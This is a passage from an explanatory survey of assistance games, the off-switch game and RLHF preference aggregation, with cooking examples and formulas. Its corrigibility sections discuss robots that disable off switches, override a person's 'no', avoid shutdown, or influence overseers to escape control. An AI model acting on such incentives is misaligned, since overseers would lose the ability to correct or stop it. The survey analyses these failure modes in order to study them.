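Three of its assumptions also limit how far its results apply to helping people. First, the assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas the assistants in the original game and in Minecraft never see it while helping someone. A real assistant might see a rating or a smile, which is only a proxy. Second, the sequence of preferences can vary but is fixed before play begins, so it can't describe someone who tires of tomato soup because the assistant keeps making it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove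 that learning faces fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Third, the person has to follow an algorithm that plans for both players, which would be difficult for a cook.

### A person who is still finding out

All these results assume that the person knows $\theta$, which is different from assuming that the person is rational. Malik and colleagues allow people to choose badly, and the human models in Minecraft make many mistakes, but in both cases the person knows what they are aiming for. The Minecraft participants could see the finished house as a transparent outline. Someone designing their own house, however, might discover that they want a bigger window only after building the wall.

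*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a simulated person who learns their own preferences by experience. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options whose average payoffs a player can discover only by trying them. A robot helps with the choice and sees what the person picks, but not how much they like it. Across 100,000 simulated games for each type of learner, a robot with the correct model of how the person learns helped all four types that learned imperfectly. A robot that assumed the person already knew their preferences and chose with some noise could leave them worse off than having no robot.

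Suppose a cook who has never tasted tomato soup makes onion soup five times in a row. If the assistant treats this as an informed choice, it will put the tomatoes away, and the cook will never find out that tomato soup would have been better. An assistant that allows for the cook still learning their own tastes might offer one bowl of tomato soup before drawing any conclusion. But to do this well, it has to estimate both the cook's tastes and what the cook believes about them, which is a much larger inference problem.

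The paper's first author, Lawrence Chan, is sceptical about the whole approach in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*. He finds it very strange to assume that people know their reward function. He also thinks that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. By 2022, developers had adopted RLHF, a cruder method with no second player and no explicit uncertainty about what the person wants. AssistanceZero weakens the objection that assistance games are too hard to apply, since it solves a game with vastly more goals than earlier methods could handle, but it doesn't answer the objection that people may not know what they want.

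### A goal that is not on the list

The other central assumption is that the set $\Theta$ contains the person's true objective. Chan thinks it almost certainly doesn't in practice. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, who developed the empowerment method in *AvE*, likewise warn that goal inference can fail if the human model or the set of candidate goals is wrong.

More evidence doesn't necessarily correct this kind of error. For example, an assistant might consider only two kinds of partner, equally likely at first: an onion lover, who takes an onion 90 per cent of the time, and a tomato lover, who does so 10 per cent of the time. Its partner actually wants the assistant to keep out of the way, and so takes whichever vegetable is further from the assistant. Over 20 trips, the partner takes 12 onions and 8 tomatoes. This evidence favours the onion lover by $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1, so the assistant becomes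 practically certain of a preference that its partner doesn't have. It then starts bringing onions, and gets in the way more.

The assistant could have noticed that something was wrong. Those 20 choices are about 340 times as likely if the person chose by coin toss as they are if the person loves onions. If the assistant's list of possibilities included "none of these", under which the person chooses at random, its belief would shift to that option. It still wouldn't know what the person wants, but it would have a reason to stop bringing onions, or to ask.

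A large set of possible goals can still leave out what a person wants if the goals are all of one kind. Each of the $10^{400}$ goals in the Minecraft study is an arrangement of blocks, so none describes a person who wants to build the roof themselves. The assistant still earns a point for every roof block it places correctly, and the study counts the drop in human actions as help, even though this person wanted to take those actions.

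## When uncertainty about the objective leads a system to accept correction

Someone who wanted to build the roof themselves can tell the assistant to stop, but this only helps if the assistant obeys. A system that maximises a fixed reward often has a reason to disobey, because it earns nothing more once it is switched off. Stuart Russell argues that a system which is unsure of the objective has a reason to obey. If its only aim is to do what the person wants, an order to stop is evidence that it was about to do something the person doesn't want. According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), Russell sees the off switch as the core of the problem of controlling intelligent systems, and this argument as a step towards "provably beneficial AI".

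### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into a small assistance game. A robot is considering one action but doesn't know the action's value to the person, $U$. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or presses the switch. The robot's payoff is always the same as the person's.

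Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ on average. A person who judges perfectly would allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring yields 0.9. In general, the gain from deferring to a perfect judge, compared with the robot's best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \min\big\{P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}.$$

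This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. Here it is the smaller of 0.9 and 0.2.

The robot gains from waiting because the person's decision depends on $U$. If the robot were shut down half the time regardless of $U$, waiting would yield only 0.35. A robot that treated the person's decision as unrelated to $U$ would do better to disable the switch.

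People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $\varepsilon$, deferring yields

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon) - 0.2\,\varepsilon = 0.9 - 1.1\,\varepsilon.$$

The robot stops deferring once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18. Most of its loss from deferring comes from the person blocking good actions. The table shows the same calculation for other beliefs, with the good outcome still worth +1.

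| Chance of harm | Value if harmful | Acting | Deferring to a perfect judge | Robot defers up to an error rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 1% | −2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.1% | −2 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.2% |
| 1% | −50 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 34% |

A robot that is nearly certain it is right will defer only to a person who almost never makes mistakes, unless it thinks being wrong would cause severe harm.

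A constant error rate is somewhat unrealistic, because people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a version of the Boltzmann model. In the first row, a person with $\beta = 2$ would block the good action 12 per cent of the time but allow the bad one less than 2 per cent of the time. Deferring then yields 0.79, so the robot waits. With $\beta = 1$, deferring yields 0.63, so the robot acts without waiting. A designer would sometimes want this. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

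Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. If they told the robot in the first row that the odds were even, acting would seem to lose 0.5 points on average. The robot would defer until the person's error rate reached a third and switch itself off beyond that, even though acting would have been worth 0.7 points. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

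### When a robot should disobey

A robot that works with the same person over time can learn from their orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a game in which the person orders an action in each round and the robot decides whether to obey. Each action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and only the person knows the weights. The robot estimates the weights from the orders, then takes the action with the highest estimated value.

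If the robot's model of the person is right, the best policy of this kind never does worse on average than blind obedience. It matches blind obedience in every round only if the person never makes a mistake. As the robot learns the weights, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for the person. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from a disobedient robot, but the gain takes longer because the robot learns less from their orders about what they want.

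This helps a cook who says "tomato" and means "onion", but not the one who has misjudged the walk and keeps ordering tomatoes.

The robot's model can also leave out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot can fetch zero, one or two onions and assumes that every onion is worth the same. Two is then best if onions are good, and zero is best if they are bad, so one is never the single best choice. The robot therefore treats an order for one onion as a mistake, even when the recipe needs exactly one.

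In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still learned what the person wanted. This suggests that it is better to give a robot too many possible objectives than too few.

Whether a robot accepts correction also depends on how it estimates the person's objective. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the reward weights that make the person's orders most probable, without using prior beliefs. If it misjudges how noisy the person is, this scales all its estimates by the same factor and leaves its choices unchanged. The same error does change the choices of the robot that would be optimal with a perfect model. The maximum-likelihood robot also obeys a person's first order as long as some set of weights could make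 that order best.

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often it would have followed each one if it had seen no other orders. If it would not nearly always have done so, its model is probably wrong, and it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err towards obedience for now.

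### Mistakes the robot does not know about

Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these guarantees fail when the design contains an error, which is when people most need an off switch. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One time in ten, a programming error flips the sign of the $\theta$ term, and the robot believes the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$.

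A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing it learns about $\theta$ will change its choice. When $\theta$ is 1, it expects 54 points but the person gets −50. This happens 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the person's average by 2.5 points. Since no outcome is worth more than 2 points to the person, they are better off without the robot. An off switch doesn't help if the robot may ignore it, because the robot counts shutdown as a loss of 54 points.

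If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can ask for the safe action and switch the robot off if it does something else, which yields 0.9 points on average. But the robot will bypass the switch if it can find a way to. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a correctly programmed robot shuts down and does no work. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would otherwise have received, a trivial benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

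One reply is that the faulty robot isn't uncertain enough. Suppose it allowed a 10 per cent chance that its sign was wrong, and only a 1 per cent chance that the person would order a shutdown by mistake. After a shutdown order, it would calculate an average loss of about 38 points from continuing, so it would stop. But this works only for errors the designers thought to include, and Carey argues that reasoning about every possible error is computationally intractable.

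The test for missing features has the same weakness. If a robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same, the robot can predict every order, pass the test and then keep doing the bad one. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify. It should work even if the rest of the system is wrong, and the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could fit within an assistance game, so he objects only to relying on uncertainty alone.

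### After the system has learned what it can

Another objection, called the problem of fully updated deference, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A robot that defers in order to learn has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it expects to learn. It then maximises its expected reward under whatever uncertainty remains, much as it would maximise a fixed reward. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. It has a reason to ask about the colour, but not about whether anyone wants the paperclips.

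The robot may also disable the switch before it has finished learning the objective. In the first row of the table above, suppose the person makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, but the robot would misjudge the action only 2 per cent of the time after studying the person's messages and past choices. Deferring yields 0.845, while disabling the switch, studying the person and then deciding yields 0.878. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective.

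A robot that has learned the right objective no longer needs correction, but faulty prior beliefs or a faulty model of the human can leave a robot confident of the wrong one. The off switch's reliability therefore depends on both those beliefs and that model.

A small, permanent doubt will make the robot defer to a person only if the robot also believes that the person would notice the harm and that it couldn't find out about the harm in any other way. Given those beliefs, a 1 per cent chance of severe harm is enough to make the robot defer to a person who errs a third of the time, as in the last row of the table. But the two beliefs are hard to hold together, because if people's behaviour shows what they would object to, the robot can usually learn it by watching them.

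When people can't say what is wrong with a plan until they see it, each new plan gives the robot a new reason to ask. This seems plausible for unusual plans, such as redesigning a city, but much less so for routine ones, such as making onion soup for the thousandth time.

### Robots that reject information and signals that mislead

Neth questions the decision theory behind the result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relate deference to a theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off on average. That theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse information because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an agent that knows it might update wrongly will sometimes do better on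 average by refusing free information.

Designers could avoid building risk-averse agents, but Neth replies that many people are risk-averse themselves and may want an agent that shares this attitude. The point about updating is a weaker practical worry because it shows that some such situation exists, but not that it is common.

Misleading signals are more worrying, because they can remove an agent's reason to defer even when it satisfies every assumption of the theorem. In Neth's example, adapted from Russell, a robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are wrong, for instance because of a bad phone line or self-deception, Rob does better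 by booking without asking.

Suppose 2 per cent of her answers are wrong, and Rob asks her but can ignore her answer. If she says no, Rob should be about 84 per cent sure that she doesn't want the hotel. But the booking would lose her only 5 points on average if she doesn't want it and gain her 45 if she does, so its expected value is still about 2.8 points. Rob therefore overrides her and books it, despite valuing the information in the theorem's sense.

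Neth considers the reply that Rob is right to do this, which is true if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the argument for uncertainty began with the difficulty of writing a correct reward, and a correct prior is presumably just as hard to write. The prior determines how much harm Rob thinks a mistake would do, and therefore how often it defers. Neth also argues that such failures would matter even if they were rare, because a single one could be irreversible, such as a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. They may not be rare either, since misleading signals are common among people. The table partly supports both sides. A robot that recognised how bad an orange sky might be would tolerate many human errors before it stopped asking, but nothing in the off-switch game ensures that it would recognise this.

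### When the person and the assistant see different things

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that an assistant may do better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person with the same objective. In their example, an assistant has code that deletes files. Only the person knows which of two versions of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code works with. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

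| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. Their best policy is then to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, which yields 1 point on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is new, and the average rises to 1.75.

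If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it observes can always defer without loss. But in some games, giving the person only some more information, or letting the assistant send only a few more messages, makes the best assistant defer less often.

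Less deference doesn't hurt the person in these games, because both players share the right objective and the payoff rises. But less deference matters if people are relying on the off switch in case the objective is wrong. A designer who looked only at the payoff would see an improvement, even though the person had fewer chances to intervene.

An assistant may also prefer to keep people less informed, because giving more information to people who ignore what they could learn from its behaviour can lead them to worse decisions. Garber and colleagues compare this to a result by Emmons and colleagues (2024), in which an assistant in an assistance game has an incentive to interfere with the person's observations. Neither result requires an assistant with selfish aims. Both come from idealised models, and Garber and colleagues assume that there is a single decision and that giving feedback is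 no burden to the person.

### Steering an assistant with one move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* studies a different kind of correction, in a model where the robot has no off switch. It defines a robot as corrigible if the person can direct it to any goal they might have, whatever the robot believed beforehand.

In its example, two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person wants A, and assumes that people build as if they were alone. Someone who wants A has to start at the side, but someone who wants B could start in either place. A block at the side therefore raises the probability of A only to a third, and the robot completes B. The robot also completes B if the person starts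 on top, so someone who wants A can't get it.

In the paper's solution, the robot expects the person to take its response into account. Someone who wants B can start on top and avoid any confusion, so the robot treats a block at the side as a request for A. The person can now get either shape, and signalling doesn't leave them worse off. The paper proves that this approach is optimal when each goal has its own signal, signalling has no downside, people are almost perfectly rational, and the person's goal is one the robot considers.

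People who don't know the code may get worse results. With the same numbers, half of those who want B, or 40 per cent of everyone, start at the side and get A. The first robot fails only the 20 per cent who want A. The paper argues that its robot still gives people more control because it responds more to what they do. That seems right for someone who uses the robot often enough to learn how it interprets them, but a new user may be better off with the first robot.

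### Override as a cost to any settled goal

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that when a system isn't uncertain at all, human override hinders almost any goal it might have. In the off-switch game, if the robot is sure that an action is worth +1, deferring to a person with error rate $\varepsilon$ yields $1 - \varepsilon$, so the robot loses $\varepsilon$ whatever the action is for. Clark is describing incentives that such a system would already have, not a penalty for designers to add.

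A goal of promoting human welfare doesn't remove the incentive to avoid being overridden. It gives the system a reason not to kill anyone, but the system could still keep anyone from using the override, perhaps by influencing the few people who hold it. Suppose 100 people oversee a system that adds up the welfare of eight billion. Ruining the lives of all 100 would lower the total by only about one part in 80 million, so a slightly larger gain from escaping their control would outweigh the loss.

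This calculation assumes that the system maximises expected utility, that only the overseers are harmed, and that the system sees no value in their corrections. Clark acknowledges that it is unclear how many real systems have settled goals in this sense, and that a system may not act on an incentive. The third assumption matters most, because if the system expects its overseers to catch mistakes that would affect all eight billion people, losing their oversight could do far more harm than the loss of 100 people's welfare. Clark agrees that a system which is genuinely uncertain of its objective would rather defer, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated and people are rational enough. Carey and Neth doubt that designers can guarantee these conditions.

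## Language-model assistants trained on one reward for many users

Developers rarely give chat assistants any explicit uncertainty about their objective. They use RLHF, which turns the judgments of many people into one score for each answer. The assistant then serves a very large number of users. Most of them had no part in those judgments, and many want different answers from the ones that score highest.

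### From comparisons to a reward

People find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write down what makes it good. In RLHF, annotators therefore read a prompt with two answers and choose the one they prefer. A reward model, which is usually a language model that outputs a number, learns to predict their choices. It normally relies on the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that an annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$:

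$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann model of a noisily rational person, applied to a choice between two answers. The predicted probability of choosing each answer depends only on the difference between their rewards. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the formula fits best when A's reward exceeds B's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

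The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward without moving far from its base policy. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the solution in the ideal case, where training finds the best possible policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose the base policy gives A and B equally often. The trained assistant then gives A 60 per cent of the time with $\lambda$ at 1, matching the annotators, and 98 per cent of the time with $\lambda$ at 10. The reward model accurately represents the annotators' preferences, yet at the higher setting users who prefer B almost never get it.

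Real reward models make mistakes, and an assistant optimised harder against one learns to exploit those mistakes more. Researchers measure this with a second, stronger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgment. As training continues, the training reward model's score diverges from the gold score. This is called overoptimisation, and longer answers and flattery are common symptoms.

One defence is to train several reward models and distrust the answers on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score that covers several versions of this idea:

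$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\lambda r}\right],$$

where the average runs over the reward models. Suppose eight out of ten models give an answer 1 point and the other two give it −1. The plain average is 0.6. The cautious score is −0.23 with $\lambda$ at 2 and −0.84 with $\lambda$ at 10, which is close to the worst of the ten. Caution therefore grows with the pressure of optimisation. (Hahami and colleagues use the same $\lambda$ for both only for simplicity.) Their result is purely theoretical, and no such rule helps when all the reward models share the same mistake.

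### What the reward model does with disagreement

A perfect reward model would end overoptimisation, but designers would still have to decide what to do when annotators want different things. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that annotators all share one reward and that their choices differ only because of noise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that annotators differ in expertise, attention, consistency and values. The formula therefore treats differences in values as behavioural errors.

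In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a single reward model trained on many users' preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited data and a separate reward value for every answer. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose an assistant suggests dinner to people who haven't said what they like. Sixty per cent rank onion soup first, fresh tomato soup second and tinned tomato soup last. The other 40 per cent rank fresh tomato first, tinned tomato second and onion last. The table shows how often people prefer each soup to the others, and the rewards that best fit these choices when onion soup's reward is set to zero.

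| Suggestion | Against onion | Against fresh tomato | Against tinned tomato | Average | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Fresh tomato | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Tinned tomato | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −1.24 |

Fresh tomato soup earns the highest reward, although most people rank onion soup first. Without the tinned soup, which nobody ranks first, onion would have won by 60 to 40.

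This is because the best fit must match each answer's *average* win rate. If the model predicted that fresh tomato soup wins less than 70 per cent of its comparisons, raising the soup's reward would improve the fit. The model can still be wrong about individual pairs. Here it predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer fresh tomato to onion, when only 40 per cent do.

Fresh tomato may still be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent rank onion last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable options, and report the classic criticism that it rewards bland compromises. Which soup is better for people on average depends on how strong their preferences are, which a comparison doesn't record.

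Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of the students come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including the information makes 80 per cent of students worse off by 1 point and the rest better off by 20. The average student gains 3.2 points, but RLHF trains the assistant to leave the information out because most students prefer answers without it. They also prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover average utilities from comparisons, however many it is given. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) proposes a method that ranks answers by average utility if people's differences are symmetric. The students in this example don't meet that condition, because a minority gain far more than the others lose.

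The loss can be large in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues bound it for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, where $\eta$ measures how reliably they pick the answer they value more. When $\eta$ is large, the best answer can be worth about $\eta$ times as much to the average person as the one RLHF selects without its penalty. No method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio better than about $\eta/2$. Reliable choosers make the problem worse because, as with a perfect optimiser, their choices reveal little about how strongly they feel.

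If annotators' choices split evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal groups may have strong, opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that a second comparison from each person can distinguish these two cases under fairly mild conditions. Roughly, this works because indifferent people contradict themselves more often than people with strong preferences do.

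Users can also gain under the Borda rule by misreporting their preferences. If the onion lovers falsely claim to prefer tinned tomato soup to fresh, fresh tomato's average falls from 70 to 40 per cent, tinned tomato's rises to 50, and onion wins with 60.

Duplicate answers cause a similar problem. Suppose people prefer B to A by 60 to 40 and B to X by 60 to 40, but prefer A to X by 75 to 25. On average, B wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 57.5 per cent. If the data also contain a paraphrase of X, A's average rises to 63.3 per cent and A takes the lead, though nobody's opinion has changed. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many similar answers around them, but someone has to decide which answers count as similar.

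A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it can't give every answer its own reward and must share parameters across answers. Ge and colleagues, whose result Halpern and colleagues present, prove that such a model may rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This can happen because fitting the other comparisons can reduce the total error more than getting the unanimous one right.

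Developers could instead reduce each set of judgments to the majority's choice before training, as many already do. This replaces the Borda rule with one that counts majority wins, and onion then comes first in the soup example. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the assistant to produce answers that people prefer to those of any rival policy, also selects onion. These seemingly technical choices therefore decide which group the assistant serves. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which the mix of annotators and the handling of their disagreements changed how trained models behaved. But as long as everyone gets the same suggestion, either the onion lovers or the tomato lovers will not get their favourite.

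### Asking before answering

An assistant can avoid the choice by asking. Suppose 60 per cent of users who make a certain request want answer A and 40 per cent want B, and that the right answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Always giving A satisfies 0.6 of users on average. Giving A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, as the lightly optimised assistant did, satisfies only $0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52$. If the assistant asks first and the question costs each user $c$ in time and annoyance, it earns $1 - c$. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

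$$1 - c > 0.6, \quad \text{or} \quad c < 0.4.$$

If 95 per cent of users wanted A, the question would have to cost less than 0.05.

This changes when the user can correct the assistant afterwards. Suppose a correction always works but subtracts $k$ from the payoff. Giving A at once then earns $1 - 0.4k$ on average, because 40 per cent of users need to correct it, so asking is better only when $c < 0.4k$. If a correction takes no more effort than answering a question, the assistant should act without asking. If the assistant is about to delete files, a correction may be impossible, and even a tiresome question is worthwhile.

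Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into a language-model assistant called REVOIR. They treat the conversation as an assistance game whose hidden objective is the user's intent. A language model proposes several possible intents and weighs each by how well it fits the conversation. The assistant then drafts questions, simulates how a user with each intent would reply, updates its beliefs and estimates how good its next action would be. It asks when

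$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{act}}(\text{after the reply}) - \text{cost of question and reply}\big] > V_{\text{act}}(\text{now}).$$

The value of acting includes the value of any correction the user might make. The rule needs no special training, but its lookahead is limited to one question.

The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, such as ones whose answer depends on which year the user means. They compared it with methods that choose clarifying questions to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent. With GPT-5.4-mini, when users could not correct the assistant, those methods gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. A question can reveal a lot about a user without changing what the assistant should do. In tests with a smaller model, REVOIR was also the only method that asked fewer questions when users could correct the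 assistant.

ADAPT, a benchmark by Patel and colleagues, is closer to the tomato cook example. An assistant prepares meals in a simulated household with over 230 objects, for a user with hidden preferences such as using non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the assistant satisfies. Given examples of users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent for the users in those examples and 56.0 per cent for new users. An assistant that Patel and colleagues had fine-tuned to ask useful questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

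These results come from users simulated by language models. In a check of the factual task, human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases on whether to accept an answer. Simulated users also don't get bored. On ADAPT, the researchers set the penalty for asking a question to almost zero because the older methods ignored it, so the results there don't show how well the assistant would weigh a real person's patience.

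### Training an assistant to ask

REVOIR needs many model calls before each reply. In *SpeakRL* (2025), Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues instead trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask clarifying questions. They used 25,000 synthetic conversations about tasks such as booking a hotel, each with an ambiguity that only a question can resolve. Training rewarded the model for using the right format and for the quality of its question as judged by another language model, but not for completing the task.

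The trained model nevertheless completed far more tasks with a simulated user, and did so in fewer turns.

| Model | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B with instructions only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Trained to imitate good conversations | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Trained on pairs of good and bad conversations | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.1% | 6.3 |

Training on pairs of conversations worked almost as well as reinforcement learning, which Acikgoz and colleagues credit for their results. In each pair, one conversation includes a clarifying question and succeeds, while the other has the same goal but no question and fails. Showing the model what happens when it doesn't ask may therefore matter more than the training algorithm.

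The reward in SpeakRL is also a proxy. It favors questions that a judge rates as relevant and precise, and it doesn't penalize needless ones. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach a model to ask long or repetitive questions. The reward didn't lengthen conversations in their tests, but every training conversation contained a real ambiguity, so a model trained only on these could easily start questioning users whose requests are clear.

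### How well models guess without asking

A model that can infer what people mean has less need to ask, and some of the same experiments suggest that current models infer it fairly well. Without any examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about half of the hidden preferences on ADAPT, nearly as many as an assistant that always asks, while asking about one eleventh as many questions. With examples of other people's preferences, it scored about 6 points higher than the assistant that always asks. A model can evidently apply what it knows about people's usual preferences to a new user.

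Claude Sonnet 4 also completed 44 per cent of the bookings without the special training, against 26 per cent for the small model, so some failures that seem to show a need for clarification may instead result from a lack of general ability. Because the researchers built or selected these tasks to be ambiguous, the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary requests are ambiguous. Someone who asks for a spelling correction, for example, rarely has a hidden preference that matters.

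The evidence on whether models notice when they are guessing is less encouraging. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer before each reply, it asked very few questions and its answers didn't consistently improve. They think it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of to consider whether it had understood the request. An assistant that guesses correctly for 95 per cent of users may also fail the same 5 per cent every time, and a developer who sees only the average has little reason to investigate.

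### Learning a reward for each user

An assistant that remembers its users' preferences doesn't have to keep asking about them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds a hidden variable for each user. The system infers this variable from the user's feedback and uses it in both the reward model and the assistant's policy. In the soup example, the reward model could give onion a high reward for one user and a low reward for another, whereas ordinary RLHF would average the two.

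Learning a complete reward model from one person's few choices would be hopeless. Low-rank reward modelling, a method by Bose and colleagues that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on, assumes that people differ in only a few ways. It learns a small set of basic reward functions $v_1, \dots, v_K$ from everyone's data, then represents each user's reward as a mixture:

$$r_{\text{user}}(y) = w_1 v_1(y) + \dots + w_K v_K(y).$$

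With five basic reward functions, the system has to learn only five weights for a new user. If one function rewards brevity and another rewards detailed explanation, a few of the user's choices may be enough to estimate how to weight them. But the basic functions can fail to cover what a user wants, just as an assistant's list of possible goals can omit the right one. If nobody in the training data cared whether recipes use metric units, no mixture of the functions is likely to express that preference.

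Some differences between annotators can be modeled without giving each annotator a personal reward. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes models in which annotators share a reward but differ in how closely their choices follow it. These models suit a group with one careful annotator and one who clicks at random, because a personal reward for the second annotator would treat random clicks as preferences.

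Another approach is to keep each user's preferences out of training altogether. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, compares training a predictor with a particular user's costs built in and training it to report accurate probabilities, to which each user then applies their own costs. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a dish contains nuts. If withholding a safe dish costs $c_1$ and serving a dish with nuts costs $c_2$, it should withhold the dish when the probability exceeds

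$$\frac{c_1}{c_1 + c_2}.$$

For someone with an allergy, $c_2$ might be 99 times $c_1$, which puts the threshold at 1 per cent. For someone who mildly dislikes nuts, the costs might be equal, which puts it at 50 per cent. With the same estimate of 5 per cent, the assistant should withhold the dish from the first person and serve it to the second. A system trained on the second person's costs might never learn to distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one, and no later adjustment could recover the distinction.

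Gans proves that accurate probabilities are at least as good for every such decision problem, assuming that building in preferences reduces the system's benefit from learning fine distinctions. He applies similar reasoning to RLHF, which he finds beneficial when the objective is stable and well aligned but harmful when objectives vary. The advantage can reverse if people find the probabilities hard to use. For example, a cook in a hurry may be better off with a plain warning than with a number and a formula.

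### When approval and benefit part

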